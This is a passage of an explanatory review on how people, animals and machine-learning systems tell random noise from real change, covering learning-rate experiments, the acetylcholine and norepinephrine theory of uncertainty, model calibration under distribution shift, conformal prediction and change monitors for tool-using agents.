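Two other studies help separate these possibilities. In one of Fang and Piray's tasks, 723 people searched for treasure on one of two sides of a beach. The instructions said that a hidden sea lion usually stayed on one side but could suddenly switch, and that waves could move the treasure. People learned more slowly when noise was high, even though they expected sudden changes. However, the learning rates came from a model fitted to people's choices, and errors in a task with only two outcomes cannot grow much as noise increases.

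Shang ran eight online experiments in which participants caught coins on a ring, with 369 people in the final sample. Participants were told in the instructions that the landing position would change on every trial, but Shang does not mention explaining the two sources of variation to them. Their learning rates still responded to noise in the expected direction, and a later study with eye tracking found the same. People therefore do not seem to need a full explanation to adjust to noise, although the phrase "on every trial" may have led them to expect drift.

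| Experiment | How the average changed | What people knew | Learning rate under high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulcu and Browning, shapes | Switches of about 35 pence | The better option might change | No consistent effect |
| Piray and Daw, bucket | Drift | The bird moves, and wind shifts the bags | Lower |
| Fang and Piray, sea lion | Switches between two sides | The animal can switch, and waves move the treasure | Lower |
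| Shang, coins online | Drift | The landing position changes on every trial | Lower |
| Foucault and colleagues, beams | Jumps of at least 90 degrees, or drift | How both the average and the noise change | Lower for errors of equal size |

How people respond could also matter. In the shape task, researchers had to infer learning rates from choices between two options, whereas the bucket, coin and beam tasks recorded each prediction directly. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024) report in *Further perceptions of probability* that how accurately people update probability estimates step by step depends on both their prior information about the task and how they give their answers.

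The reviewers of the preprint by Foucault and colleagues also questioned its evidence on learning rates. People often left the paddle where it was after a small error, and in the experiment with jumps they moved it on only about 20% of trials with the smallest errors. Suppose someone moves the paddle after 20% of small errors and every large one, and always corrects half of the error when they move it. Their average learning rate would appear to rise from 0.1 after small errors to 0.5 after large ones, even though they never judged whether a change had occurred.

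The models in the preprint included a similar reluctance to move, but the researchers did not test whether a constant learning rate with this reluctance would explain the data equally well. They have promised to add that comparison and fit the models to individual participants. Editors at the journal eLife judged the evidence from Foucault and colleagues solid for most conclusions but incomplete for some. The objection about paddle movements does not apply to the choice of paddle size, which is the better evidence that people can tell a changed average from changed noise.

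### Mice

Animal experiments can show whether adapting to noise requires verbal explanation. In one experiment, presented at a computational neuroscience conference in July 2026, mice worked for direct electrical stimulation of the brain's reward system, which kept them motivated through thousands of trials. The researchers changed the noise by varying the chances of reward, and changed the volatility by varying how often those chances switched.

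Simulations predicted that the best learning rate would rise with volatility and fall with noise, and the mice's learning rates followed this pattern. The simulations also predicted that mice should explore more when either factor increased, but the mice kept the same balance between trying options and repeating the best one. The model that best explained their behaviour estimated noise from the mouse's own prediction errors and volatility with a simple rule of thumb.

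If the result holds up, instructions are not necessary for adapting to noise, at least after long experience. People in the shape task had only 60 trials per block. But the mouse experiment separated noise from other influences less cleanly than the bucket task did, because moving a reward's probability closer to 50% increases the noise but can also make the better option harder to tell from the other. The results are also preliminary, since they have appeared only in a short abstract without effect sizes.

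### Does anxiety alter the estimate of volatility or of noise?

In 2015, Browning and colleagues reported that anxious people adjusted their learning rates less between stable and volatile conditions. One possible explanation is that anxious people fail to detect volatility. Shang reviews two others, that they confuse volatility with noise or that they learn quickly in all conditions and so have little room to speed up. Piray and Daw's simulated learner learned quickly in all conditions when it underestimated the noise.

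Fang and Piray tested these ideas by giving their 2,532 participants questionnaires about anxiety, depression and other symptoms. They first compared two groups with extreme patterns of learning, the stochasticity-blind (about 14% of the sample) and the volatility-blind (about 12%). The stochasticity-blind group scored higher on anxiety and depression combined than the volatility-blind group (p = 0.023). But scores did not differ significantly across these two groups and a third group with normal responses (p = 0.071), so the evidence that stochasticity-blind people are unusually anxious is weak.

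Across the whole sample, people with higher anxiety and depression scores tended to have higher learning rates overall, but their scores were not related to how much they adjusted to volatility or to noise. The link with overall learning rate was very small, accounting for about 0.5% of the variation between people. It appeared again in the 723 people who did the two-sided tasks, but in separate analyses of those tasks it was significant only in the version where people tried to avoid losses. In that version, people with higher scores also reduced their learning rates less under high noise. Fang and Piray advise caution about this result because it comes from a single exploratory test.

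Weaker adjustment to volatility was instead associated with a separate score based mainly on gambling and, to a lesser extent, compulsive buying and problem gaming. This association was about as small, but it appeared in the bucket task and both two-sided tasks.

Shang found no relationship between anxiety or depression and how people adjusted to volatility or noise, either in the online experiments or in the later eye-tracking study. In the later study, the pupils of more anxious people responded less to volatility, although their learning did not differ. By contrast, in a 2023 experiment that Shang describes, more anxious people updated their estimates more than others did after clear reversals in the chance of an electric shock, from 90% to 10% or back, and less after isolated odd outcomes. This suggests that they separated change from noise better in that condition. The difference did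 not appear when the reversals were smaller.

The recent large samples therefore give little support to the idea that anxiety specifically reduces adjustment to volatility. They fit better with the idea that anxious people learn slightly faster in general. But faster learning doesn't show whether a person overestimates volatility or underestimates noise, because the learning rate depends only on the ratio of the two. In the quietest block of the bucket task, a person who believes the volatility is twice its true size will learn at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.39, and so will a person who believes the noise is half its true size.

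The first of the two people would expect prediction errors with a variance of 32 and the second a variance of 16, while an ideal learner would expect about 26. A task in which people also indicate how widely they expect outcomes to vary, as they did by choosing a paddle, could therefore distinguish an anxious person who overestimates change from one who underestimates noise.

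## Does the brain signal the two kinds of uncertainty separately?

A person or animal that adjusts to both noise and change needs some internal estimate of each. The best-known proposal, from Yu and Dayan's *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (2005), is that two brain chemicals signal them separately. Acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, the known unreliability of a cue, and norepinephrine (also called noradrenaline) signals unexpected uncertainty, which arises when the context changes. Both chemicals reach the whole cortex from small groups of cells deep in the brain, norepinephrine from the locus coeruleus in the brainstem and acetylcholine mainly from the basal forebrain.

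### A learner that keeps one hypothesis

In the coloured-arrows task described earlier, the experimenter can change the predictive colour and its reliability without warning, while arrows of the other colours point at random. The task combines two older ones. In the first, the cue stays the same but is sometimes wrong, and drugs that act on acetylcholine alter how much people and animals rely on it. In the second, the relevant cue changes. Rats given idazoxan, which raises norepinephrine, learned faster that visual cues had replaced location as the guide through a maze.

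An exact solution would have to consider every colour, every reliability and every possible time of the last switch. Yu and Dayan think this is too much for a brain, so their learner keeps a single hypothesis, which it describes with four quantities:

- the colour that it currently assumes is predictive
- the number of trials since it adopted that colour
- the estimated share of trials on which the colour misleads, which acetylcholine (ACh) signals
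- the probability that the colour is the wrong one, which norepinephrine (NE) signals

Each correct prediction lowers both ACh and NE. A miss has two possible explanations. If the assumed colour is still the right one, a miss has probability ACh. If another colour has taken over, the assumed colour now points at random and misses half the time. The learner therefore abandons its colour after a miss if

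0.5 × NE > ACh × (1 − NE)

which is the same as

NE > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

This is Bayes' rule with a cut-off at even odds, so the learner gives up its hypothesis once a change is more likely than not. The table shows what the rule requires at the three miss rates Yu and Dayan simulated. The last two columns assume that a switch occurs every 200 trials on average and that the estimated miss rate stays fixed.

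| Estimated miss rate (ACh) | Doubt needed before a miss (NE) | Misses in a row before the learner gives up | Average evidence per trial after a real switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 1.61 nats |
| 15% | 23% | 4 | 0.34 nats |
| 30% | 38% | 8 | 0.09 nats |

Misses are so rare with a reliable cue that two in a row are enough to indicate a change in the environment. When the cue is unreliable, misses are common, so each one is weaker evidence of a change. The learner therefore takes longer to detect a change in the noisy context, and by Lorden's limit any other detector would too.

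After giving up a colour, the learner watches ten trials before it picks a new one. In a simulated session of 600 trials, it followed the switches closely, with occasional false alarms, mostly when the cue was unreliable. Its predictions were nearly as good as those of exact inference over a wide range of cue reliabilities.

### Too little of either chemical

Yu and Dayan then halved each signal in the simulation. With half the norepinephrine, the learner noticed the first switch late and missed the second, which is perseveration. Its acetylcholine signal slowly rose because it attributed the accumulating misses to an unreliable cue. Under the rule, a higher acetylcholine level also raises the threshold for suspecting a change, so the mistake becomes harder to correct. The volatility-blind learner described earlier makes a similar mistake.

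With half the acetylcholine, the learner underestimated the noise, so it treated ordinary misses as significant and raised frequent false alarms, much like the stochasticity-blind learner. Surprisingly, the model predicts that halving both signals does less damage than halving either one, because lower norepinephrine partly makes up for a threshold that is too low. Yu and Dayan cite animal studies in which clonidine, a drug that reduces norepinephrine, relieved learning and memory problems caused by damage to the acetylcholine system.

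### Drugs and brain scans in people

Marshall, Mathys and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty*, tested the theory with drugs. They gave 128 healthy volunteers a placebo or a single dose of a drug that blocks some receptors for norepinephrine, acetylcholine or dopamine. In each of 1,200 trials, the volunteers saw one of four images and pressed the matching button as fast as they could. The probability of each image depended on the previous one, and these hidden probabilities changed every 50 trials. People respond faster to an image they expect, so the researchers used reaction times to measure belief.

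They fitted a version of the hierarchical Gaussian filter to the data from 124 volunteers. One of its parameters sets how fast a person revises the image probabilities in general, and another sets how fast they revise their estimate of volatility. Compared with placebo, the drugs had these effects:

| Receptors blocked | Learning the image probabilities | Revising the volatility estimate |
|---|---|---|
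| Norepinephrine | No significant effect | Faster (p = 0.037) |
| Acetylcholine | Slower (p = 0.011) | Faster (p = 0.005) |
| Dopamine | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The acetylcholine result fits the prediction that people with too little acetylcholine mistake chance events for change. However, the drug also slowed responses overall and weakened the link between reaction times and every belief in the model, so it may have impaired performance more broadly. Of the people given the drug, 86% guessed they had taken an active drug, compared with 50% of the placebo group.

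The norepinephrine result is weaker. It was not significant after correction for testing three drugs, unless the researchers left body weight out of the analysis. Its direction also fits the theory poorly. In Yu and Dayan's simulations, too little norepinephrine makes a learner too slow to infer that the context has changed, and too little acetylcholine makes it too quick to do so. Here, the norepinephrine and acetylcholine drugs both moved the volatility parameter the same way. The comparison is loose because that parameter describes beliefs about volatility, not doubt about the current context. Marshall and colleagues suggest that norepinephrine normally keeps the volatility estimate steady, which is a different role from signaling that the context has changed.

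Brain imaging gives some support for separate signals. In *The Neural Representation of Unexpected Uncertainty during Value-Based Decision Making* (2013), people played a six-armed bandit task in a scanner, and a Bayesian model estimated each kind of uncertainty from the outcomes they saw. Unexpected uncertainty was associated with activity in several cortical areas and in the locus coeruleus. Risk and estimation uncertainty were associated with activity in other cortical regions, so the brain may separate at least three kinds of uncertainty.

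But activity in the locus coeruleus fell when unexpected uncertainty rose, and the theory predicts the opposite. Jepma and colleagues suggest that the cells' background firing may drop while their bursts in response to events get larger. They advise caution, because such a small nucleus is hard to locate with standard scans. A scan also cannot establish which chemical the active cells release.

Pupil size is another indirect measure. *How uncertain are you?* reports that unexpected uncertainty produced a sustained widening of the pupil after feedback, as the theory would suggest if pupil size tracks norepinephrine. It also reports that noise made real changes harder to detect, and concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty are not independent.

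### Norepinephrine in rats and mice

The best evidence for the norepinephrine half of the theory comes from rats. In *Orbitofrontal noradrenaline supports adaptive learning-rate adjustment in probabilistic reversal learning* (Plat, Chevallier and colleagues, 2026), rats chose between two levers whose chances of reward regularly swapped, at several levels of noise. The model that best explained their choices kept separate estimates of noise and volatility and recalculated its learning rate on every trial. Norepinephrine in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that helps to update the links between actions and outcomes, followed the volatility estimate. It dropped in stable periods and rose immediately after a swap, according to *how the brain tunes its learning rate under uncertainty*, a summary from IGF, one of the institutes involved.

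The researchers then removed the link between volatility and learning rate from the model. The altered model predicted more perseveration after swaps, but no problem in stable periods or when rewards were certain. Suppressing the pathway from the locus coeruleus to the orbitofrontal cortex in rats produced the same pattern, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation. *How does the brain adapt to uncertainty?*, a statement from CNRS, the French national research organisation, notes that nobody has yet demonstrated the mechanism in humans.

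In other experiments, norepinephrine also helped animals give up an outdated strategy, but the effect depended on where it acted. In *The Projection-Specific Noradrenergic Modulation of Perseverative Spatial Behavior in Adult Male Rats*, rats had learned which three arms of a maze held food. When the food moved, rats whose norepinephrine supply to the anterior cingulate cortex was suppressed kept returning to the old arms, though that group had only five rats. Cerpa and colleagues found that rats needed norepinephrine in the orbitofrontal cortex to update their actions, but silencing the supply to the nearby prelimbic cortex did not cause the same deficit.

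Recordings from single cells also fit the theory only partly. In *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026) recorded 241 norepinephrine cells in 19 mice that licked one of two tubes for water, while the tubes' chances of giving water changed over time. All but one of the cells fired more just after the cue to choose, which came on every trial and did not indicate a change. Cells in the upper part of the locus coeruleus, which supplies most of the cortex's norepinephrine, tended to fire more when a mouse switched tubes, which fits the theory.

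After the outcome, however, the cells that project to the cortex followed reward prediction error, firing more the better the outcome was compared with what the mouse expected. A signal that the environment has changed should also respond to outcomes worse than expected. Some other cells did fire when no reward came, but they did so regardless of how much reward the mouse had expected.

INCIA's *Alessandro Piccin et al. in Cell Reports* summarises another rat experiment, in which unexpected rewards triggered bursts of norepinephrine in the orbitofrontal cortex, and larger bursts predicted faster adaptation to a new rule. After the options swap in a reversal task, a reward from the formerly poor option is both better than expected and evidence that the rule has changed, so the bursts could signal either one. An experiment could separate the two by stopping rewards from the formerly good option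 without improving the other, so that the change produced only worse-than-expected outcomes.

Su and colleagues' findings in mice also weaken one of the theory's anatomical arguments. Yu and Dayan thought norepinephrine suited a brain-wide alarm partly because cells in the locus coeruleus seemed to behave alike. In the mice, most cells supplied a limited set of regions, and cells in different parts of the locus coeruleus were active at different moments. Researchers have also proposed different roles for norepinephrine. *Pharmacological and pupillary evidence for the noradrenergic contribution to reinforcement learning* describes the hypothesis that norepinephrine sets the balance between exploring new actions and repeating learned ones, which a learner could do without estimating whether its environment has changed.

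### What does acetylcholine signal?

The evidence on acetylcholine is a harder problem for the theory. In *Acetylcholine modulates prefrontal outcome coding during threat learning under uncertainty*, Tu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained mice to run between two food sites by either of two paths. An air puff hit them on 75% of runs along one path and 25% along the other. Normal mice learned to prefer the safer path and, after several days, kept choosing it even after an occasional puff. When the researchers boosted acetylcholine release in the prefrontal cortex during each puff, the mice kept abandoning the safer path after a single puff. They learned normally when one path always brought a puff and the other never did, so the boost impaired learning only when outcomes were noisy.

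Under the threshold rule, extra acetylcholine should have made the mice more tolerant of a chance puff, but it made them less tolerant. The experiment does not test the theory directly, because the theory concerns an acetylcholine level that changes slowly with experience, whereas the researchers added brief bursts of it. Tu and colleagues also warn that too much acetylcholine can be as harmful as too little.

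The result fits better with an earlier version of the theory. *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty* (Yu and Dayan, 2002) models a learner that tracks a drifting value with a Kalman filter and makes a larger correction when a prediction error is improbably large. Norepinephrine represents the size of the error relative to the learner's uncertainty. Acetylcholine represents the variance of the learner's estimate, which is estimation uncertainty and should speed up learning. In the 2005 task, acetylcholine instead represents the cue's miss rate, which is mostly known noise and should make the learner slower to conclude that the environment has changed.

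Yu and Dayan acknowledged in 2005 that their acetylcholine signal covers both ignorance and inherent randomness, which play different roles. Most of the drug evidence suggests that acetylcholine signals ignorance. Blocking acetylcholine slowed learning in the button-pressing task, and Marshall and colleagues cite a study by Vossel and colleagues in which galantamine, which increases acetylcholine, made people learn faster. Only the faster revision of volatility estimates under the blocker suggests that acetylcholine signals randomness.

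Experiments also link acetylcholine to adapting to change. *Spatially heterogeneous acetylcholine dynamics in the striatum promote behavioral flexibility* found that mice with larger acetylcholine responses to an unexpected lack of reward were more likely to switch options (a correlation of 0.67 in 11 mice). *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* found that acetylcholine release in the striatum of rats increased during reversal learning. If each chemical signalled only one kind of uncertainty, this role would belong to norepinephrine. But acetylcholine in the striatum comes largely from local cells, whereas the theory is about acetylcholine supplied to the cortex, so these findings limit the theory's scope more than they refute it.

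### What remains of the theory

Good causal evidence supports the claim that norepinephrine in parts of the frontal cortex helps animals adapt after a change, at least in rats. Evidence also supports the claim that acetylcholine affects how quickly people learn. The evidence does not favour the idea that each kind of uncertainty has its own chemical, or that a single alarm signal reaches the whole brain. A direct test of whether each kind has its own chemical would need to measure both chemicals while varying noise and change separately, which none of these experiments did.

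The threshold rule doesn't depend on the chemistry, and it applies to an agent using a tool as well as to an animal following a cue. The 0.5 in the formula is the chance of a miss after a change. For a search service that fails on 90% of calls once broken, 0.9 replaces the 0.5. If the service normally fails on 10% of calls, the agent abandons it after a failure if its doubt beforehand exceeded 10%. If the service normally fails on 40% of calls, the threshold is 31%.

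The design uses few resources because it stores only one hypothesis, but an agent may not meet its requirements. The learner must already know how often changes occur and how the old cue or tool will behave after one. The cut-off at even odds is right only if halting needlessly is as harmful as trusting too much. The learner must also keep its estimate of ordinary failures separate from its doubt about the tool, because an agent that stores only one number for overall uncertainty cannot apply the rule.

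## Does a well-calibrated model know when the world has changed?

Most machine-learning models express their uncertainty as a single number, their confidence in an answer. Even if that confidence is well calibrated, it is reliable only under conditions like those of the calibration test.

### How researchers measure calibration

The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

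ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose an agent states its confidence before each of 100 search calls, first with a sound tool and then with a broken one:

| Stated confidence | Calls | Successes, sound tool | Gap | Successes, broken tool | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 44 (88%) | 0.02 | 20 (40%) | 0.50 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 0.10 | 9 (30%) | 0.40 |
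| 50% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 0.05 | 4 (20%) | 0.30 |

With the working tool, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05. With the broken tool, it is 0.43, although the agent's confidence is the same in both cases. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* defines ECE over a data distribution, so a model's ECE depends on the conditions it works in.

The failure can also go unnoticed, because calculating ECE requires knowing which predictions were right. An agent can tell at once that something is wrong when a tool returns an error message, but it may never detect that its search service has started returning plausible but outdated papers.

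A low ECE doesn't require any knowledge of individual cases. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model that always predicts the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. The earlier tool was sound half the time and failed 50% of calls overall. An agent that always gives it a 50% chance of success has an ECE of zero over the whole record, but its estimate never shows which state the tool is in.

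Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates successes from failures. The *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, penalises both poor calibration and poor separation.

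### Confidence in distorted images

Ovadia and colleagues carried out the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under changed conditions. They trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. One method was *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out clean data. Another was an *ensemble*, the averaged prediction of ten networks trained separately on the same data. On a standard set of small images, the ECE across the distorted versions was as follows:

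| Method | Lower quartile | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, unadjusted | 0.057 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling did best of the three where distortion did little harm, but the ensemble was clearly better where the harm was large. Every method became less reliable as distortion increased. On advertising-click data, temperature scaling gave worse Brier scores than no adjustment when the data changed.

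Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, however, found that three newer image models were underconfident on familiar photographs, and that their ECE fell as distortion increased. This is partly because their initial underconfidence offset a second error, which was that their confidence fell less than their accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 86% of clean images with an average confidence of 77%. If distortion cuts both figures to 60%, its calibration improves, even though its confidence fell by only 17 points while its accuracy fell by 26.

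Correcting the underconfidence removes this cancellation. For one of the designs, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.034 at the strongest distortion. The cancellation only partly explains the newer models' better calibration, since their confidence also rose less relative to accuracy than the older models' did. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) likewise found better calibration under change in classifiers built on large pretrained models, whichever calibration method the researchers applied. Using examples from outside the model's categories in the calibration method improved calibration further.

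Tests on satellite images show that this progress is not general. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 pretrained image encoders, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers. On two data sets where all encoders received the same colour images, those trained on satellite or aerial pictures had an average ECE of 0.023, and those trained on ordinary photographs had 0.024. Under heavy simulated cloud, these averages rose to 0.44 and 0.25 respectively. The results on clean images gave no indication of this difference.

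The satellite-trained encoders' internal representations changed less under distortion, although they lost just as much of the information needed for the task. They therefore gave the part of the model that assigns confidence little indication of a problem. Letting the models abstain when their confidence was low did not help either. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy was 15%, but their confidence was still high enough that they answered almost every time.

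### Confidence in language models

Language models' confidence also falls too little when a task gets harder. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

In one test, the models estimated a person's age at death and the chance that their estimate was within a given number of years of the truth. For the narrowest range, within one year, their average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was about 10%. Among the chat models, each extra point of difficulty added about 0.7 points of overconfidence, so their confidence barely responded to difficulty. Among models trained to reason at length, each extra point added less than 0.2 points. However,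 the difficulty was visible in the question, and a model has no such cue after a hidden change.

Training can make a model's confidence more reliable in new conditions, but not fully reliable. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. This improved calibration on unfamiliar sets of questions, but some miscalibration remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need correct answers to learn from. When the language of the questions changed, its expected calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw word probabilities. But a variant that was well calibrated in familiar conditions did worse than the raw probabilities when it was transferred between sets of mathematics problems.

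### Can an ensemble separate ignorance from noise?

If an agent could measure its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, a rise in the epistemic part might warn it of a change. Ensembles offer a way to try. The calculation uses *entropy*, which is highest when all outcomes are equally likely and zero when one is certain:

- total uncertainty = entropy of the networks' averaged forecast
- aleatoric part = average entropy of the individual forecasts
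- epistemic part = total minus aleatoric, which measures disagreement

With two networks forecasting whether a call will succeed, the results in nats are:

| Forecasts of success | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 95% and 95% | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same total, but only the second shows disagreement. *Dropout*, which takes less computation, gets varied forecasts from one network by switching off random parts of it.

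The third row could describe two networks that learned from the same logs before a tool broke overnight. Disagreement between the networks can reveal unfamiliar inputs, but requests to the broken tool look the same as before, so the networks still agree even though the results have changed.

The networks in an ensemble can agree even when the inputs have changed. In the satellite study, ensembles did not fix calibration under heavy distortion. Their members shared one fixed encoder, so if the encoder lost the relevant information, none of them had it. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise, also tend to rise and fall together. In 2024, Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues compared many methods on a large collection of photographs and found none in which each estimate tracked only its own source of uncertainty. An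 agent that treats a high epistemic estimate as a sign of something new may therefore be reacting to ordinary noise.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee without relying on the model's confidence. It uses the sizes of past errors to build a range around each prediction. Suppose an agent predicts a response time of 500 milliseconds for every call and has recorded 99 errors. If the 90th smallest error is 16.5 milliseconds, the agent forecasts a time between 483.5 and 516.5 milliseconds.

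If the next call comes from the same process, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which puts the call inside the range. This works for any prediction method, although a poor one produces wide ranges. The 90% is an average over calls, so the chance can be lower for some kinds of call and higher for others.

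The argument requires the data to be *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of the outcomes is equally likely. A regime change breaks this condition. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and the typical time rises to 520 milliseconds, the same range covers only about 36% of calls.

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, restores the average by adjusting the range after every outcome. The agent keeps a working miss rate a, which starts at 0.1, and builds each range to miss that share of calls:

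new a = a + g × (0.1 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and g sets the speed of adjustment. With g at 0.02, a miss lowers a by 0.018, which widens the next range, and a hit raises a by 0.002. These changes cancel out only when one outcome in ten is a miss, so coverage returns to 90% in the long run, however the data change.

But the method does not show why the errors grew. Suppose the agent keeps predicting 500 milliseconds, and one of two things happens:

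| What changed | Half-width needed for 90% coverage | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time rises from 500 to 520 | About 33 ms | Predict 520, with a half-width of 16.5 ms |
| Standard deviation of the noise rises from 10 to 20 | About 33 ms | Keep predicting 500 |

Adaptive conformal inference eventually produces roughly the same range in both cases. In the first case, the range has the right coverage even though the prediction is out of date, so an agent that looked only at coverage would have no reason to correct the prediction.

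### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A *conformal test martingale* uses the same ranking to collect evidence of change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a bet. For each outcome, the monitor calculates a *p-value*, roughly the share of recorded errors that are at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, but small ones become common if the model has started to make larger errors.

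An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on small p-values. In one simple bet, each p-value p multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 − p, so 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45 and 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. The chance that wealth ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. CUSUM, by contrast, will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

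Because the multiplier never exceeds 1.5, wealth can't pass 100 in fewer than 12 calls, even if every error is extreme. If the gambler starts just as the typical response time rises from 500 to 520 milliseconds, the alarm goes off after about 16 calls on average. It takes longer if the gambler has lost money during a long stable period. Prinster and colleagues therefore also describe a version that limits how often false alarms occur, instead of the chance of ever having one, which lets it react sooner.

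The standard martingale raises an alarm for any change it can detect, including harmless ones. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its predictions remain good if its patients become younger and it already has data on many young patients, but not if a new microbe makes the disease more severe in children.

Their system, WATCH, adapts to the first kind of change by reweighting its records. If young patients are now three times as common, each past error on a young patient counts three times as much. WATCH runs two martingales side by side, one that looks only at the inputs and one that looks at the reweighted errors:

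| Input monitor | Error monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | Stays quiet | The inputs changed mildly, and reweighting was enough |
| Detects a change | Raises an alarm | The inputs changed too much for reweighting |
| Stays quiet | Raises an alarm | The same inputs now lead to different outcomes |

Prinster and colleagues tested medical spending data in which one group of patients became more common after the 500th case. The model's ranges still covered at least 90% of outcomes, but the standard martingale raised an alarm. WATCH raised no alarm and narrowed its ranges. When images were made progressively brighter, WATCH raised no alarm at mild or medium distortion but did at the strongest level.

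On three data sets, WATCH detected a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes after about 116 to 190 cases, with the chance of a false alarm set at 1%. A method that directly tracked how often predicted ranges missed the outcome needed 537 to 803 cases. That is a large improvement for a hospital with thousands of patients, but an agent that makes 50 calls in a task would finish before WATCH raised an alarm.

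The guarantee also has a condition that the first versions of the paper omitted. Each new case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added it after finding a counterexample with three observations, and they report that their experiments are unaffected. An agent may break this condition, since its next action often depends on what happened last.

WATCH comes closer than the other methods here to identifying a cause, but it doesn't distinguish a shifted average from increased noise, since both lead to the diagnosis in the last row. To tell them apart, the agent would still have to check whether most of the errors have the same sign.

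### High entropy with opposite meanings

Many agent systems use a simpler signal, the entropy of the language model's probabilities for its next word. When entropy is high, they do extra computation, such as simulating several actions and comparing the results. This assumes that extra computation always helps when entropy is high.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, tested the assumption with three small language models on six kinds of task. They measured the correlation between entropy and the benefit of extra computation, with these results on four of the tasks:

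| Task | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |
| Multi-step questions | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| Fact checking | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Programming | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |

A negative number means that extra computation helped less, or did harm, where entropy was high. Li and colleagues explain the reversals by distinguishing two kinds of uncertain state. In one, the agent has several reasonable options, and comparing them helps. In the other, its evidence is missing or misleading, and further simulation builds on the same faulty basis.

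Their test of this explanation had mixed results. Giving one model the correct evidence for the multi-step questions raised the correlation from −0.04 to +0.31, as they expected. Restricting the evidence should have lowered it, but it rose to +0.12. The reversals are better established than the explanation. When the researchers reversed the direction of a learned rule for when to use extra computation, the success rate on multi-step questions fell from 95% to 58%.

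The experiments are about the value of extra computation, not detecting change, but the same ambiguity affects an agent that treats high entropy as a sign of change. Its entropy may be high because the search service has stopped returning useful papers, or because the agent has found two equally good ones. A threshold on entropy alone would stop the agent in both cases. It could also miss a broken service that returns wrong but convincing answers, since these may leave entropy low.

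### Confidence built up under the old regime

Confidence that was justified before a change can also delay recovery afterward. In *The Silent Scholar Problem*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) ran a simulation, with no language model, of an agent that tracks 100 propositions. For each one, the agent counts the observations for and against, discounting old ones as new evidence arrives. The share of evidence supporting each proposition was 80% for the first 500 steps and 20% from step 501.

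As with other discounting methods, a longer memory made the agent more accurate before the change but slower to adapt afterwards. Chong and colleagues also compared an agent that checked the propositions it was most uncertain about with one that chose propositions at random. The uncertainty-guided agent learned faster while the evidence was stable, but it had larger errors than the random agent just after the change. In a second simulation, where evidence on some propositions was much more common than on others, it again had larger errors just after the change and overtook the random agent only at about step 900.

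This kind of uncertainty is a poor way to detect change. Suppose an agent that never forgets has counted 80 observations for a proposition and 20 against, and the true rate then drops to 20%. The agent needs 100 more observations to lower its belief from 80% to 50%, while an agent that started with 8 for and 2 against needs only 10. Because the formula counts every observation as added knowledge, the first agent's uncertainty falls over those 100 observations, from a standard deviation of 0.040 to 0.035, even though its estimate is still 30 points too high.

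Chong and colleagues suggest discarding most of the accumulated counts when an observation is surprising enough, which would amount to a simple change-point detector.

### How well agents predict their own success

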